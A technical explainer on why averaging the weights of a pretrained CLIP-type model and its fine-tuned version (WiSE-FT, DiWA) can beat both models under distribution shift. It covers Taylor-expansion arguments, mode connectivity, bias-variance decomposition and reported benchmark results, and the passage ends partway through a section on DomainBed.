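# Why averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights can beat both models under distribution shift

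## A mixture of two models that outperforms both

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks of identical design into one. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long chain of simple calculations. The numbers that control those calculations, often hundreds of millions of them, are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Each weight in one network has a counterpart in the other, so averaging each pair produces a third network. When one network is a general-purpose model and the other is the same model after extra training on a specific task, the average sometimes classifies unfamiliar images more accurately than either.

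### CLIP, fine-tuning and distribution shift

Many image classifiers start from pretraining, a long first round of training on a large and varied dataset without a specific task in mind. OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in 2021, after training it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the web. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. During training, CLIP learned to pick out the text that belonged to a given image from 32,768 randomly sampled texts. This pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushes those of mismatched ones apart.

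A model with this ability can sort images into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, the user supplies the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the classifier chooses the text that fits the image better. If g(x) is the vector of image x and w<sub>k</sub> is the vector of the text for class k, both scaled to length one, then the score of class k is the inner product w<sub>k</sub> · g(x), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses zero training examples from the task. The text vectors, stacked together, do the same job as the final layer of an ordinary classifier, so the pretrained model has a complete set of weights for the task before any training on it. This model is called the zero-shot model, and its weights are θ<sub>0</sub>.

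Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples from the task, starting at θ<sub>0</sub> and ending at the fine-tuned weights θ<sub>1</sub>. The usual task in this literature is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14@336px, which takes images 336 pixels wide) on ImageNet and raised its accuracy on the test images from 76.6% to 86.2%.

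Those test images resemble the training images. Data from the distribution that supplied the fine-tuning examples are the reference data. In use, a classifier also meets drawings, odd camera angles and cluttered kitchens, and such shifted data come from a different but related distribution. Five test sets stand in for them here:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh attempt to reproduce the original test set.
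- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ImageNet Sketch has sketches in place of photographs.
- ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs that an older standard network misclassified.

Fine-tuning lowers accuracy on these sets. OpenAI had already found a milder version of the problem when it fitted a new final layer to ImageNet. Accuracy rose by almost 10% on ImageNet but, on average, not at all across seven datasets that test robustness. When Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning change every weight, average accuracy on the five shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Zero-shot CLIP had been the first model whose accuracy on these sets was consistently well above what its ImageNet score would predict, and fine-tuning removed part of that advantage.

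### The method and its headline result

Their remedy has two steps, and they named it WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. First, fine-tune the zero-shot model in the standard way. Second, average the old weights and the new:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ<sub>0</sub> + α θ<sub>1</sub>, with α between 0 and 1.

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average. A weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterward becomes 0.25 at α = 0.5. Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and the models in between form the interpolation path. Each mixture is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either endpoint, and trying another α requires no further training.

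Accuracy stayed high along the whole path between the two models' weights, which was surprising. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks trained from different random weights typically gives a network that does no better than guessing. In this case, the fine-tuned model had started from the pretrained model's weights.

| Test set (accuracy, %) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
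|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 77.4 |

At the best α, the average over the five shifts is 77.4%, 4.0 points above the zero-shot model and 8.8 above the fine-tuned one. For the last column, Wortsman and colleagues chose the best α separately for each row after seeing the scores, so the 77.4% and the 87.1% belong to different mixtures and both are slightly inflated. The α = 0.5 column reports results for a single model, which beats both endpoints on all six test sets.

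The ImageNet row is also surprising, because moving the weights halfway back to their pretrained values improves performance on exactly the kind of image that fine-tuning optimizes for. The same happened on six other fine-tuning datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the error rate fell from 1.4% to 0.7%.

Overly aggressive fine-tuning may explain some of the average's advantage, but not all of it. In experiments with a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates (the size of each training step) that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies on shifted data up to 8 points apart. The fine-tuned model's 68.6% on shifted data therefore depends partly on the settings chosen. But no learning rate or length of training in those experiments matched the best mixtures. On shifted data, the zero-shot model is also harder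 to beat than the fine-tuned one, and its 73.4% doesn't depend on the fine-tuning settings.

### Above the line, and above both endpoints

It is easy to run two claims together here. The weaker one compares the mixture with a straight line between the endpoints' accuracies:

Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α) Acc(θ<sub>0</sub>) + α Acc(θ<sub>1</sub>).

Choosing between the two models at random for each image, with probability α of using the fine-tuned one, reaches that line without averaging any weights. At α = 0.5, this would score (73.4 + 68.6)/2 = 71.0% on the five shifts. A mixture at 72% would be above the line but still pointless, since the zero-shot model alone scores 73.4%.

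The stronger claim is that for some α the mixture beats the better endpoint:

Acc(θ(α)) > max{Acc(θ<sub>0</sub>), Acc(θ<sub>1</sub>)}.

Wortsman and colleagues write the inequality with "≥", which α = 0 or α = 1 satisfies trivially, but their measurements support the strict version. When the endpoints are equally accurate, the line is flat and the two claims coincide. The further apart the endpoints are in accuracy, the more room there is for a mixture to beat the line without beating the better endpoint.

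The weaker claim holds whenever averaging does not break the network and accuracy falls slowly at first as the weights move away from the better model. Such a mixture could give the same answers as the better model along most of the path between the two. Because averaging can fail badly in neural networks, even this claim needs an explanation, but the explanation only has to show why the network keeps working along the path.

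Suppose the zero-shot model gets 734 of 1,000 shifted images right. For the mixture to get 774 right, it must correct at least 40 of the zero-shot model's errors, plus one more for each new error it makes. Using one endpoint for every image cannot achieve that. Choosing between the endpoints by coin flip can't either, because the expected score is an average of the endpoints' scores and so never exceeds the higher one. To beat both, the mixture must agree with different endpoints on different images and be right more often than not when it does, or give correct answers that neither endpoint gives.

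### Six more shifts

The distinction affects how to interpret the second set of results in the 2021 paper. Wortsman and colleagues tested six further shifts: two sets of video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust), two re-creations of CIFAR-10, and two tasks from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice. In FMoW, the model classifies the content of satellite images and is scored on its accuracy in the worst-scoring region. In iWildCam, it identifies the animal in photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations and is scored on macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

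| Shifted test set (%) | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| WILDS-FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| WILDS-iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

The equal mixture is between 1.7 and 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model. The largest gain, on YTBB-Robust, is almost entirely accuracy that fine-tuning had lost. The mixture reaches 89.7% there, well above the average of the two models' accuracies (81.2%) but 6.1 points below the zero-shot model. Even the best α improves on the zero-shot model by only 0.2 points. The much smaller gains on the CIFAR and WILDS sets are better evidence that a mixture can outperform both models.

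The WILDS results are the most puzzling. The zero-shot model scores below 30% on both the satellite and wildlife datasets, far behind the fine-tuned model, yet giving it half the weight in the mixture raises the satellite score by 3.5 points and the wildlife score by 6.2.

### Other models, and measurements from 2026

The effect also appears in other models. In the same paper, the best mixture beat both endpoints on the average of the five ImageNet shifts for a smaller CLIP, for ALIGN and two sizes of BASIC (Google models that also learn from images and text), and for an image model that had never trained on captions. The margin varies a good deal. For the larger BASIC model, the zero-shot endpoint scored 84.1% and the fine-tuned one 76.3%. The equal mixture scored 83.4%, below the zero-shot endpoint, and the best α gave 85.0%.

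With newer models, the mixture still outperforms both of its components, but by smaller margins. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested the method on SigLIP2, a more recent model of the CLIP type. On ImageNet, the zero-shot model scored 78.5%, the fine-tuned model 82.8% and the equal mixture 84.8%. Averaged over four shifts, their scores were 71.8%, 60.5% and 72.8%. The mixture's one-point gain over the zero-shot model on these shifts comes mostly from ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, where it gained 5.2 points. It gained 1.0 point on ImageNet-A, tied on the sketches and lost 2.2 points on ImageNet-R.

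They also report less encouraging results on the two WILDS tasks for the smaller CLIP model. On shifted satellite images, the best mixture reached 42.1%, compared with 40.2% for fine-tuning, but on the wildlife photographs it reached 33.1%, compared with 35.6%. The fine-tuning figures come from another group's runs, not from the fine-tuned model used in the mixture, so the wildlife shortfall may reflect a difference in training. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the 2021 gains on WILDS hold generally.

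*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) reports a harsher test. DFN5B ViT-H/14-378, another recent CLIP-type model, was fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species with only the species' names as text, then tested on 348 classes of birds that were absent from the fine-tuning data. This test is harsher than the ImageNet ones because the categories are new as well as the pictures. The zero-shot model classified 82.93% of these birds correctly and the fine-tuned model 71.55%. The mixture at α = 0.25 reached 83.60%, above both. At α = 0.5 it reached 82.25%, which is 5 points above the line but slightly below the zero-shot model, so a mixture can beat the line without beating both models. On the 200 species from the fine-tuning data, the equal mixture scored 91.46%, against 88.83% for the zero-shot model and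 91.06% for the fine-tuned model.

A gain of 0.67 points, from one training run and five values of α, could easily be chance. It is more credible because the mixture also beat both endpoints in the other held-out results from Onda and colleagues. When the model had to match the new birds to descriptions of their plumage, without their names, the endpoints scored 13.85% and 13.74% and the equal mixture scored 15.06%. In a second run, whose fine-tuning texts included such descriptions, the corresponding figures were 13.87%, 15.14% and 17.00%.

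Wortsman and colleagues offered some early hints about the cause but did not claim to have found it. They described the exact shape of the loss landscape (how error varies as the weights change), and the connection between error on reference data and error on shifted data, as "still open problems". One candidate explanation is that averaging nearby weights acts like averaging predictions, so some errors cancel. Others are that the two models rely on different features of the image, or that their confidence levels are balanced well enough for each to determine the prediction where it is right. Mixing may also act as regularization by limiting how far fine-tuning can move the model, or the average may lie nearer the centre of a broad region of low error.

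## When averaging weights acts like averaging predictions

Most explanations of the mixture's advantage start from a different way of combining two models: run both on the same image and average their scores for each class. If f(x, θ) stands for the scores that a network with weights θ gives to image x, this output average, or ensemble, is

(1 − α) f(x, θ<sub>0</sub>) + α f(x, θ<sub>1</sub>).

The output average is easier to reason about than the weight average f(x, (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub> + αθ<sub>1</sub>), because each model's scores enter it separately. Where one model's score is too high and the other's too low, the errors partly cancel. The weight average produces only one set of scores, so there are no separate errors to cancel directly. A result about output averages applies to the weight average only if the two averages give nearly the same scores.

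### The Taylor argument

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, adapt the usual justification from earlier work on weight averaging and state it as a lemma for any number of models with equal shares. For two models with shares 1 − α and α, the averaged weights are θ<sub>α</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub> + αθ<sub>1</sub>. If d = θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>, the zero-shot model's weights are θ<sub>α</sub> − αd and the fine-tuned model's are θ<sub>α</sub> + (1 − α)d.

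Over a short distance, a smooth function changes almost in proportion to the step. A first-order Taylor expansion around θ<sub>α</sub> makes this precise:

f(θ<sub>0</sub>) = f(θ<sub>α</sub>) − α ∇f · d + O(Δ²)

f(θ<sub>1</sub>) = f(θ<sub>α</sub>) + (1 − α) ∇f · d + O(Δ²)

Here ∇f is the gradient at θ<sub>α</sub> (how fast the output changes with each weight), Δ is the distance from θ<sub>α</sub> to the farther of the two models, and O(Δ²) is a remainder no larger than some constant times Δ². Now multiply the first line by 1 − α and the second by α, and add them. The gradient terms are equal and opposite, so they vanish:

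(1 − α) f(θ<sub>0</sub>) + α f(θ<sub>1</sub>) = f(θ<sub>α</sub>) + O(Δ²).

So averaging the models' outputs gives the same result as averaging their weights, up to an error of order Δ². The requirement that Δ be small is called locality. Ramé and colleagues split the error of a weight average into four terms, and the last comes from this requirement.

The function f(θ) = θ², which has a single weight, shows how quickly the gap between weight averaging and output averaging grows as the models move apart. For weights 1 and 1.2, the weight average gives 1.1² = 1.21 and the output average gives (1 + 1.44)/2 = 1.22. For weights 1 and 3, the results are 4 and 5. The weights are ten times as far apart in the second case, and the gap is a hundred times as large, 1 instead of 0.01.

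Distance is only half of the matter. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, bound the gap by

α(1 − α)/2 × curvature × |d|²,

plus smaller terms of third order. Curvature measures how fast the gradient itself changes. It is 2 for θ², and the formula then gives exactly the gaps of 0.01 and 1 found above. Two models can be far apart in a region where the network's output is nearly linear in the weights and still satisfy the approximation, or be close together in a sharply curved region and violate it.

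The lemma alone can't explain a gain in accuracy, because the benefit of averaging outputs also shrinks with the square of the distance. Suppose the correct output in the toy example is 2. At weights 1 and 1.2, the two models have a mean squared error of 0.657, the output average 0.608 and the weight average 0.624, so the weight average keeps about two-thirds of the improvement. If the correct output is 1, the weight average does slightly better than the output average (0.044 against 0.048). How much of the gain weight averaging keeps therefore depends on the curvature and the direction of the errors, not just on how close the models are, and it has to be measured for a real network.

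### The exact case: fine-tuning only the classifier

The approximation becomes an equality when fine-tuning leaves CLIP's image encoder alone and changes only the final layer. With the class vectors as the columns of a matrix W, the scores are g(x) · W, and multiplication distributes over addition:

g(x) · [(1 − α)W<sub>0</sub> + αW<sub>1</sub>] = (1 − α) g(x) · W<sub>0</sub> + α g(x) · W<sub>1</sub>.

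The left side is the weight average and the right side is the output average. Wortsman and colleagues also tested this case, in which only the classifier is fine-tuned. Averaged over the five ImageNet shifts, the zero-shot model scored 73.4%, the model with the fine-tuned classifier 72.6% and the equal mixture 75.9%. The mixture beat both endpoints on each of the five sets. Ordinary averaging of predictions can therefore produce the gain without any nonlinearity in the weights. The mixture was 2.5 points above the zero-shot model here, compared with 3.5 points when fine-tuning changed every weight, so averaging predictions also produces most of the gain.

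The linear case explains little of the improvement on ImageNet, the reference data. When only the classifier was fine-tuned, the best mixture scored 85.3%, 0.1 points above the fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning, the margin was 0.9 points.

Averaging outputs can help even when the models share no training history. Wortsman and colleagues combined zero-shot CLIP with EfficientNet-L2, a separately trained classifier of a different design that scored 71.5% on the five shifts. An equally weighted average of their outputs scored 78.8%, well above both models. Their weights can't be averaged, because the weights in one model have no counterparts in the other. A shared training history does matter for whether averaging weights can imitate averaging outputs.

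### Closeness, barriers and linear features

When fine-tuning changes the encoder too, the equality becomes approximate, and three different conditions appear in the literature as reasons to trust it. It is easy to treat them as the same condition, but they can come apart:

- **Closeness:** the averaged models lie near each other in weight space, relative to the curvature. This is locality, the premise of the Taylor argument.
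- **A path without a barrier:** the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) does not rise along the straight line between the models. The usual name is linear mode connectivity.
- **Feature linearity:** at every layer, the mixture's features (the numbers that the layer passes on) are close to the same mixture of the two models' features.

Ramé and colleagues tested what happens as the weights move farther apart. They fine-tuned many models from the same starting weights and evaluated them on artistic images, which were absent from the fine-tuning data. With moderate variation in the training settings, the weight average closely tracked the output average and was slightly but consistently more accurate, possibly because the models share features. With extreme variation, or with classifiers that started from different values, the weight average could be less accurate than its members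 were on average.

Their larger comparison, on five datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, shows how good the approximation is in favourable conditions. When the classifier started from random values, averaging the outputs of 20 models gave 67.1%, averaging their weights gave 66.8%, and single models scored 64.6%. When it started from a classifier fitted in advance, which keeps the fine-tuned weights closer together, the figures were 67.2%, 67.6% and 65.6%. Differences on individual datasets could be larger. On TerraIncognita, with the random start, averaging outputs beat averaging weights by 2.1 points.

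In practice, Ramé and colleagues relax the closeness requirement and ask only that the path between the models have no loss barrier. This is a weaker requirement, because a mixture that copied the better model's outputs would have no barrier even though it would not average the two models' outputs. However, exact averaging of the endpoints' outputs does rule out a barrier if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of an average never exceeds the average of the losses. The loss along the path then cannot rise above the straight line between the endpoints' losses.

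A common starting point makes barriers less likely but does not rule them out. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that straight paths without barriers typically need either shared early training or a rearrangement of one network's weights to match the other's. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states as a theorem that fine-tuned models stay in the pretrained model's basin, a connected region of low loss, and concludes that the straight path between them has no barrier. But the "theorem" restates experimental observations from 2020, and the conclusion needs the further assumption that the basin is roughly convex, because a straight line between two points in a curved basin can cross a region of higher loss.

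Feature linearity comes closest to the approximation the explanations rely on, because at the last layer the two are the same. Zhou and colleagues tested it on pairs of models fine-tuned from one pretrained network on different tasks, such as recognizing digits rotated by different angles. For each image, they compared the mixture's features with the average of the two models' features. These had nearly the same direction and length, although the two models' features clearly differed. This held even for pairs without a barrier-free path, which is possible because models fine-tuned on different tasks can have very different losses on the same data. More pretraining made the features more linear, while the length of fine-tuning mattered less.

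For a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version, the strongest evidence is that the path between them has no barrier. Wortsman and colleagues found that the mixture's accuracy stays above the straight line between the endpoints' accuracies for every α they tried, on ImageNet and all five shifts. The two models' weights are plausibly close, since fine-tuning starts at θ<sub>0</sub> and takes small steps, but the distance between them is not informative without the curvature.

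The evidence for feature linearity between the pretrained and fine-tuned models is indirect. Zhou and colleagues mostly measured pairs of fine-tuned models, and in one of their proofs they assume the property for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair. In their closest measurement, they created two models by moving the pretrained weights 40% of the way toward the fine-tuned weights and the same distance in the opposite direction. The average of the two models' features was close to the pretrained model's features. This tests the line through the pretrained and fine-tuned weights from α = −0.4 to α = 0.4, which doesn't reach the fine-tuned model. The test also used images from the fine-tuning task rather than the shifted images whose results need explaining.

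Wortsman and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging predictions for fully fine-tuned CLIP. Both improved on the usual trade-off between accuracy on the reference and shifted distributions, but their results differed. They also proved that the two averages coincide if the network's output is exactly linear in its weights along the path between the two models. That condition is too strong for real networks, since replacing a fine-tuned model with its linear extrapolation from the pretrained weights lowers performance, according to a 2023 finding cited by Zhou and colleagues.

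The approximation can still be good for a pair that fails that test, because interpolation produces smaller errors than extrapolation. In the toy example, extrapolating θ² in a straight line from 1 to 1.2 gives 1.40 instead of 1.44, an error of 0.04, while interpolating at the midpoint gives an error of 0.01. It is therefore reasonable to apply arguments about output averages to this pair as approximations, but not to expect them to predict differences of a few tenths of a point.

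### Low barriers with lost accuracy

A small loss barrier between two models does not guarantee that interpolating their weights preserves accuracy. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) split a training set into two parts, trained one copy of a network on each part from the same initial weights, and interpolated between the two sets of trained weights. They defined the barrier as the highest loss on the path minus the mean loss of the two endpoints. In some cases the barrier stayed between 0.1 and 1, which they count as small, yet the interpolated model's accuracy was up to 15% below the endpoints' average.

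A barrier of 1 is not obviously small. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, it means the typical probability given to the correct label has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. But accuracy can drop sharply even when the barrier is tiny. If there are two classes and the probability of the correct label falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on 15% of the images, average cross-entropy rises by only 0.006, while accuracy falls by 15 points. The Taylor argument has the same limitation because it applies to scores and losses, and a small change in scores can reverse a close decision.

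The experiments also show that the similarity of two networks' weights doesn't determine whether there is a barrier between them. Simple fully connected networks could have nearly perpendicular weight vectors and no barrier, while deeper image networks had barriers despite very similar weights. This fits the role of curvature in the bound. Because these networks started from random weights rather than a pretrained model, the 15% loss doesn't estimate what happens to CLIP, but it does show that accuracy along the path has to be measured separately.

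### Averaging everything the network stores

Some networks store numbers that are not trained weights, such as the running mean and variance that batch normalization uses to rescale signals inside the network. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, found that these statistics can change the result of mixing weights.

One study examined object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, after fine-tuning on a narrow set of categories. It measured coverage, the share of objects outside those categories that at least one of the detector's top-ranked boxes still matches. For one detector, OWLv2, fine-tuning lowered coverage from 97.96% to 78.00%, and from 90.06% to 37.82% under a stricter standard for a match. Averaging the two models' weights and normalization statistics, with one quarter from the pretrained model and three quarters from the fine-tuned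 one (α = 0.75), raised coverage in every tested combination of three detectors and two fine-tuning domains. It lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning task by at most 2.47 points.

On one architecture, they treated the weights and the statistics separately. Re-estimating the statistics on data from the fine-tuning domain, a standard recommendation, gave indistinguishable task accuracy but 2.2 to 4.8 points less coverage than mixing them with the pretrained statistics.

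The Taylor argument suggests why this can matter. The output is f(θ, s), where s is the stored statistics. If the mixture averages the weights but keeps the fine-tuned statistics s<sub>1</sub>, the gradient terms for the weights still cancel, but those for the statistics leave (1 − α) ∇<sub>s</sub>f · (s<sub>0</sub> − s<sub>1</sub>). The error is proportional to the change in the statistics, not to its square, so it shrinks much more slowly as the models get closer. The CLIP vision transformers used for the main results avoid this problem because they normalize each input separately and store no running statistics.

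## Bias, variance and covariance in averages of similar training runs

If averaging weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging outputs, we still need to explain why averaged outputs should be more accurate on shifted data than the individual models. A long-standing explanation from statistics separates the errors that all the models share from the errors that differ between them. Ramé and colleagues extended this explanation to averaged weights and used it to predict which distribution shifts averaging can handle. Their method, Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), fine-tunes one pretrained model many times and averages the resulting weights, without including the zero-shot model.

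### The four terms

Chance affects every training run, through the examples that happen to be in the training set, the order in which the run uses them, and settings such as the learning rate, which DiWA draws at random. Let f(x) be the final model's output on input x, y the correct output, and f̄(x) the mean output over all the runs that could have happened. The expected squared error of one model is

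E[(y − f(x))²] = (y − f̄(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²].

The cross term vanishes because f(x) − f̄(x) averages to zero. On the right, y − f̄(x) is the bias, the error that remains in the mean output. The other term is the variance, the spread of individual runs around that mean.

Now average the outputs of M runs. If every run has the same expected output, the average has it too, so the bias stays the same. The variance of the average is the expected square of a sum of M deviations, divided by M². Squaring the sum gives M products of a deviation with itself, each worth one variance, and M(M − 1) products of deviations from two different runs. The expected value of such a product is the covariance:

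covariance = E[(f<sub>1</sub>(x) − f̄(x)) (f<sub>2</sub>(x) − f̄(x))].

Averaging weights in place of outputs adds the locality error from the Taylor argument. Over the shifted data, this gives

expected error = bias² + variance/M + (M − 1)/M × covariance + O(Δ²),

where Δ² now stands for the expected squared distance between the weight average and its farthest member.

Two runs with nothing in common would have zero covariance. DiWA's runs share their pretrained weights and often their training data, and if they are otherwise independent, the covariance is exactly the part of the variance that comes from what they share. Suppose that bias² is 0.15, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.02, and ignore the locality term:

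| Models averaged | Bias² | Variance/M | (M − 1)/M × covariance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.186 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.174 |
| Very many | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Averaging can reduce the expected error by at most 0.08, the variance minus the covariance, and adding a second model achieves half of that reduction. Covariance can't exceed variance, so apart from the locality term, the average never has a higher expected error than a single run. If all the runs gave identical outputs, the covariance would equal the variance, 0.10, and the expected error would be 0.25 in every row.

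### Correlation shift enters the bias

To see what a distribution shift does to the bias, write f<sub>S</sub>(x) for the correct output on reference data and f<sub>T</sub>(x) for the correct output on shifted data. Ramé and colleagues assume that labels contain no noise and that the mean output f̄(x) is within a small ε of f<sub>S</sub>(x) on every input that can occur in the reference data. That is reasonable for a large, well-tuned network with plenty of data. Where the two distributions overlap, the runs on average output f<sub>S</sub>(x) when the correct answer is f<sub>T</sub>(x), so over the shifted data

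bias² = correlation shift + support mismatch + O(ε).

The correlation shift is the average of (f<sub>T</sub>(x) − f<sub>S</sub>(x))² over all shifted inputs, counting those that could not occur in the reference data as zero. If labels are 0 or 1 and the shift reverses the label of 15% of the inputs, this term is 0.15, which is all of the bias in the example above. Averaging more runs would not reduce it, because each run has learned the same outdated relation.

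Support mismatch is the squared bias on inputs that never occur in the reference data. Because of it, diversity shift can involve bias as well as variance, although the theory is usually summarized as linking correlation shift to bias and diversity shift to variance. Sketches are a diversity shift for a model fine-tuned on photographs, but all the runs may misclassify a given sketch in the same way. Averaging doesn't remove that error, because it is bias. Ramé and colleagues point out that the reference data alone can't constrain the labels of such inputs. Pretraining can help if it gives sketches and photographs of the same object similar features.

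### Diversity shift enters the variance

The result on variance needs a more idealized network. In the kernel regime, a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its predictions then depend on a kernel K(x, x′), a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Ramé and colleagues take the variance from the theory of Gaussian processes, a statistical model in which predictions become less certain farther from the training examples. They also assume that every training example has the same similarity λ to itself and almost none to the others. The variance at a new input x is then approximately

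K(x, x) − Σ K(x, x<sub>i</sub>)²/λ,

with the sum running over the training examples x<sub>i</sub>. Take K(x, x) = λ = 1 and a single training example with any similarity to x. If the similarity is 0.9, the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If it is 0.2, the variance is 0.96. Training pins down the output near the training examples and leaves it free elsewhere.

Averaged over a test set, the formula becomes

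mean variance = n/(2λ) × MMD² + terms that depend only on the test inputs,

where n is the number of training examples. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two sets of inputs look to a kernel, here K². Its square is the mean similarity within the training set plus the mean similarity within the test set, minus twice the mean similarity between them.

For a fixed test set, variance grows as the training inputs move away from it. The formula is less useful for comparing two test sets, such as ImageNet photographs and sketches, because its other terms change too.

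MMD is computed only from inputs, so a change in labels alone should not affect it. *OoD-Bench* (2021), which introduced the division into diversity and correlation shift, reports that MMD was insensitive to the correlation shift in variants of ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits.

### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation uses squared error, while classifiers usually train on cross-entropy and are compared on accuracy. Most of it carries over to cross-entropy. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) uses a version in which bias is the loss of a central prediction and variance is the average divergence of the individual predictions from it. The central prediction is the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose there are two classes, and two equally likely runs give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.40.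 The central prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.75, for a loss of 0.29, and the remaining 0.11 is variance. Averaging the two models' scores before converting them into probabilities also gives 0.75. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) proves a decomposition with a covariance term in a framework of proper scores, which are losses that forecasters expect to minimize by reporting the probabilities they believe.

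Averaging can reduce accuracy on an input even when it lowers the squared error. If three independent runs each output the correct label, 1, with probability 0.4 and otherwise output 0, bias² is 0.36 and the variance is 0.24. Averaging the three outputs lowers the squared error from 0.60 to 0.44, as the theory predicts. But the average exceeds 0.5 only if at least two runs are right, so accuracy falls from 40% to 35.2%.

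The runs in DiWA are identically distributed because each draws its settings from the same ranges. Checkpoints saved along a single run are not, since later ones have had more training. Ramé and colleagues make them identically distributed by numbering them at random, which leaves their average unchanged. The formula does not apply without changes to a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version, because the two come from different procedures and have different expected outputs.

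The least realistic assumption is the kernel regime, which requires the network to be close to linear in its weights. That is too strong a condition for real fine-tuned networks. The argument also has a gap, because in this theory trained networks normally differ through their random starting weights, but the proposition holds the starting weights and the training data fixed. A linear model that trains to zero squared error from a fixed starting point reaches the same solution whatever the order of its examples. In the strict kernel regime, the runs would therefore hardly differ, except through settings such as weight decay.

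The assumption that training examples interact weakly fails whenever a dataset contains similar images. If two training images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and to the new input, the simplified formula gives a variance of 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62, which is impossible, while the full Gaussian-process formula gives 0.15. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that training examples interact in blocks by the end of training. They sketch a repair that keeps one example per block and treats the result as an upper bound, but they do not prove it. The proposition is better evidence that variance is higher far from the training data than of how much higher it is.

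### Diversity against closeness

The distribution shift largely determines the bias and the variance, so improving the average requires lowering the covariance by making the runs less alike, with different settings, data or starting values. These changes also move the weights further apart, which increases the locality term.

The tests on artistic images described earlier put numbers on this trade-off. The images come from OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, and the other three styles (clip art, product pictures and photographs) supplied the fine-tuning data. The mild settings varied the learning rate by up to a factor of 5, the extreme ones by a factor of about 30, and the extreme ranges for batch size and weight decay were wider too. A single model scored 62.9%. Averages of 20 runs scored as follows:

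| Classifier's starting values | Training settings | Weight average (%) | Output average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different starting values raised the output average by 1.4 points, as expected when covariance falls, but lowered the weight average by 2.3 points. Extreme settings lowered both, partly because some of them train bad models, but the weight average fell by 10.7 points and the output average by only 1.8. In another test, on pairs of models, a larger gap between learning rates made the predictions more diverse, and when the rates were very different, the weight average no longer approximated the output average.

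When models share no training, averaging their weights produces a model that does little better than guessing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) confirms this for independently pretrained models, but reports that averaging weights works slightly better than averaging outputs in continued pretraining, where the models had a common starting point.

### Separate runs against a single run

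Each of the five DomainBed datasets contains several domains, such as drawing styles or camera locations. A model is trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. According to *OoD-Bench*, diversity shift dominates in all five datasets, so the theory predicts that averaging should help.

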